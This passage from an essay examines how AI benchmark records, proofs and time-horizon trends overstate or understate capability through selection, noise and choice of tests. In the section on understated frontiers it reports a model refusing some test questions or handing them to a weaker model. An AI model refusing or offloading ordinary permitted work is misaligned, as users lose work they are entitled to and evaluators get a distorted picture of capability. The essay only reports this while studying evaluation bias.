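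Time horizons also don't apply to every kind of work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as jobs take humans longer. Agents still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they complete in minutes some jobs that take a professional much longer.

### Proofs and the missing count of attempts

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

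A verified proof has no measurement noise, so e is zero in the formula for the overstatement, and the result needs no correction, however many failed attempts came first. A reliable checker also makes a large search effective. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one 63% of the time, and the checker will identify it.

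Selection becomes a problem when people judge how good AI is at mathematics in general from a famous success, because they also need to know how many problems of similar difficulty the AI tried and failed to solve. The table shows what one success implies about the chance of solving another problem of the same kind.

| Problems attempted | Share solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
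| 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |

The proof is correct in all three cases, but outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth without a published success rate on comparable problems. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because it counts failures too. A developer could provide the same information for open problems by listing them before the search starts and later reporting every outcome.

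The success rate would also have to be measured on the system whose capability is in question. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model achieved together, and is weaker evidence of what the model would do alone or with a less skilled partner.

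One success is enough to show that AI can do something. The proof, for example, shows that AI can make a decisive contribution to one of the hardest problems in mathematics. The number of attempts matters only for claims about how often AI can do so.

### Why trends are more accurate than records

Each record may be too high, but the rise between two records can still be accurate:

measured rise = true rise + later overstatement − earlier overstatement

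If two records are overstated by the same amount, the errors cancel in the measured rise between them. Suppose 100 equally good models take a 500-question test and get about half the questions right. If the noise in their scores is independent, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the record is 5.6 points too high on average. If 1,000 equally good models take the same test later, the record is 7.2 points too high on average. The tenfold increase in models adds only 0.73 standard deviations, or 1.6 points, to the measured rise.

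Noise from the choice of questions also shrinks as scores approach 100%. If the later models get 90% right, the noise is 1.3 points and the record is about 4.3 points too high. That overstatement is smaller than it was at the first test, even though there are many more models, so the measured rise is slightly smaller than the real one.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index began near zero, where noise is small, and have moved toward the middle of the scale, where it is larger. If six equally good agents had competed at each date, the overstatement in the top score would have grown from about 1 point to 4. That growth would account for about 3 of the 38.8 points by which the top score rose.

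Errors in the human completion times affect METR's trend much less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The possible bias from assigning stronger people to the harder tasks remains untested. It would have led METR to underestimate the length of those tasks relative to the easier ones, which could also change the doubling time.

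Comparing earlier and later models does not remove a bias that grows over time. According to human judges, the automation rate rose from 3.3% for the earlier models to 8.3% for Opus 4.8, but scoring with the Center for AI Safety's automated judge would have shown a rise from about 3% to 18.8%.

### The largest jump is also a selected result

The largest jump in a series of noisy measurements tends to overstate the real improvement because it was selected for its size. People who claim that progress has suddenly accelerated often point to such a jump.

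Suppose each new model is 1 point better than the last and each score has independent noise of 1.5 points. The difference between two successive scores then has noise of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Over ten steps, the largest measured jump will average at least 1 + 1.54 × 2.1, or about 4.3 points, even though every true improvement was 1 point.

A jump that size probably combines bad luck for the earlier model and good luck for the later one. The next model is compared with that inflated score, so it will tend to look about 0.7 points worse instead of 1 point better. Noise can therefore make steady progress look like a breakthrough followed by a stall.

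The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is, on its own, weak evidence of acceleration. According to Cotra, the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months. The long-run trend would have taken it to between 6 and 7 hours, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6.

Comparing the whole series before and after a suspected change gives stronger evidence. Epoch AI did this and found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another programming test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test. Developers have specifically trained models for programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

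Some jumps are too large for selection to explain fully. The 23.3-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index has a standard error of 4.0 points. If it were the largest of ten steps with equal noise, selection would account for about 6 points, leaving about 17.

But the choice of test is another source of noise in a claim about general capability, because a different test would have shown a different gain. Anthropic's table gives percentage scores for both models on 11 tests, and every score rose. The gains range from 4.6 points on a set of office tasks to 37.3 on a robotics simulation, with a median of 16.7. Someone who mentions only the robotics result reports more than twice the median gain. The median is also uncertain, since Anthropic chose which tests to include.

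A jump may also look large because of the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore extend a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement. A little luck can also move a horizon a long way within the 2-to-30-minute range.

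*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of capability. Even if scores contained no measurement error, a doubled score would not show that capability had doubled.

### Single successes and reliable work

Many tests report how often a model succeeds on one try, but users often need it to succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when answers had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

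This drop comes from a difference in what the two scores measure, not from a winner's curse. At 97%, the standard error from the choice of questions is only 0.7 points, and repeating the single-try test would give about the same score. But a model with an independent 3% chance of failing each try would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. In practice, some questions are probably harder than others for a given model, so the failures need not be independent.

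Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest questions a model can answer and hide its failures on easy ones. Their own exam is biased in the other direction, because they built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, so the exam tends to make models look slightly less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

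METR's curve shows how much task length can fall when users demand reliability. Solving it for the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time is also more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

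The gap is larger in tests on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, even though two had the highest scores on its general capability index. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

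*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Luck in METR's measurements could explain a factor of about two, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tasks and from the projection, which uses a general index to estimate horizons that METR had not measured.

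METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a real but limited practical gain from a newer model. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's success rate was almost four times that of Opus 4.6, though the software around the models also differed. These ratios measure different things, so the smaller one doesn't show that the larger one is wrong. But a fourfold rise in a test score doesn't necessarily mean that people become four times as productive.

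### Why reports may understate the frontier

Published scores can also be too low, because an evaluator who gives a model poor tools or too little time will miss some of what it can do. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two kinds of software, got rates of 1.7% and 0.8%, and reported the higher one in their main results. This keeps unsuitable software from lowering the model's score, but choosing the better of two scores introduces a small winner's curse, and here the difference was only two projects. METR avoids both problems by choosing the software on separate tasks.

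Safety restrictions can also lower scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 sometimes refused a test question or passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. If Fable 5 would have scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, the switches lowered its overall score by 1.6 points. If a model instead refused 8% of tasks, would have solved 60% of them, and had every refusal counted as a failure, it would lose 4.8 points. Errors of this size could cancel the upward bias from the winner's curse on many leaderboards.

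The most capable models may not appear in public results. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. METR warns that its published time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every release and publishes horizons only for public models.

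Outsiders can rarely measure how far ahead the internal models are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

A rough calculation suggests that unreleased models could matter more than luck. If the best internal model is six months ahead of the best public one, and time horizons keep doubling slightly less than twice a year, the internal model's horizon would be about 1.9 times as long. Luck might overstate the horizon of the best of three public models by a factor of 1.7. So a record public result can exaggerate the tested model's ability and still fall short of the frontier.

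### How much to discount each kind of claim

The table ranks claims from the smallest discount to the largest. The ranking and figures are judgments based on the evidence rather than calculations. The discounts account for measurement flaws as well as luck. They don't account for stronger unreleased models that may exist. Such models would raise an estimate of the frontier but wouldn't make any reported result more accurate.

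| Claim | Suggested discount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked theorem is true | None | A verified proof has no measurement noise |
| A score rose by ten or more standard errors on a well-graded test | Up to about a tenth of the rise | Even a large hidden search could add only a few standard errors |
| Capability followed a steady trend for several years | Little from the growth rate, but the current level could be wrong by a factor of two | Constant errors cancel from the trend but remain in the level |
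| One model made an exceptional jump | At least a quarter of the jump, and possibly all of its excess over the trend | People notice the jump because it is the largest |
| A new training method is much faster, according to its developers | Often more than half of the gain | Retests of optimizers found weak baselines and gains that faded in larger models |
| A self-improving system made a large gain on its own small selection set | From half to nearly all of the gain | The system chose its changes using the same score |
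| A new record beats the old one by less than a point | All of it, until someone repeats the comparison | Many increases on SWE-bench Verified were smaller than the estimated overstatement |
| AI is generally capable because it achieved a few famous successes | Impossible to calculate without the number of attempts | The success rate could be close to 100% or below 1% |
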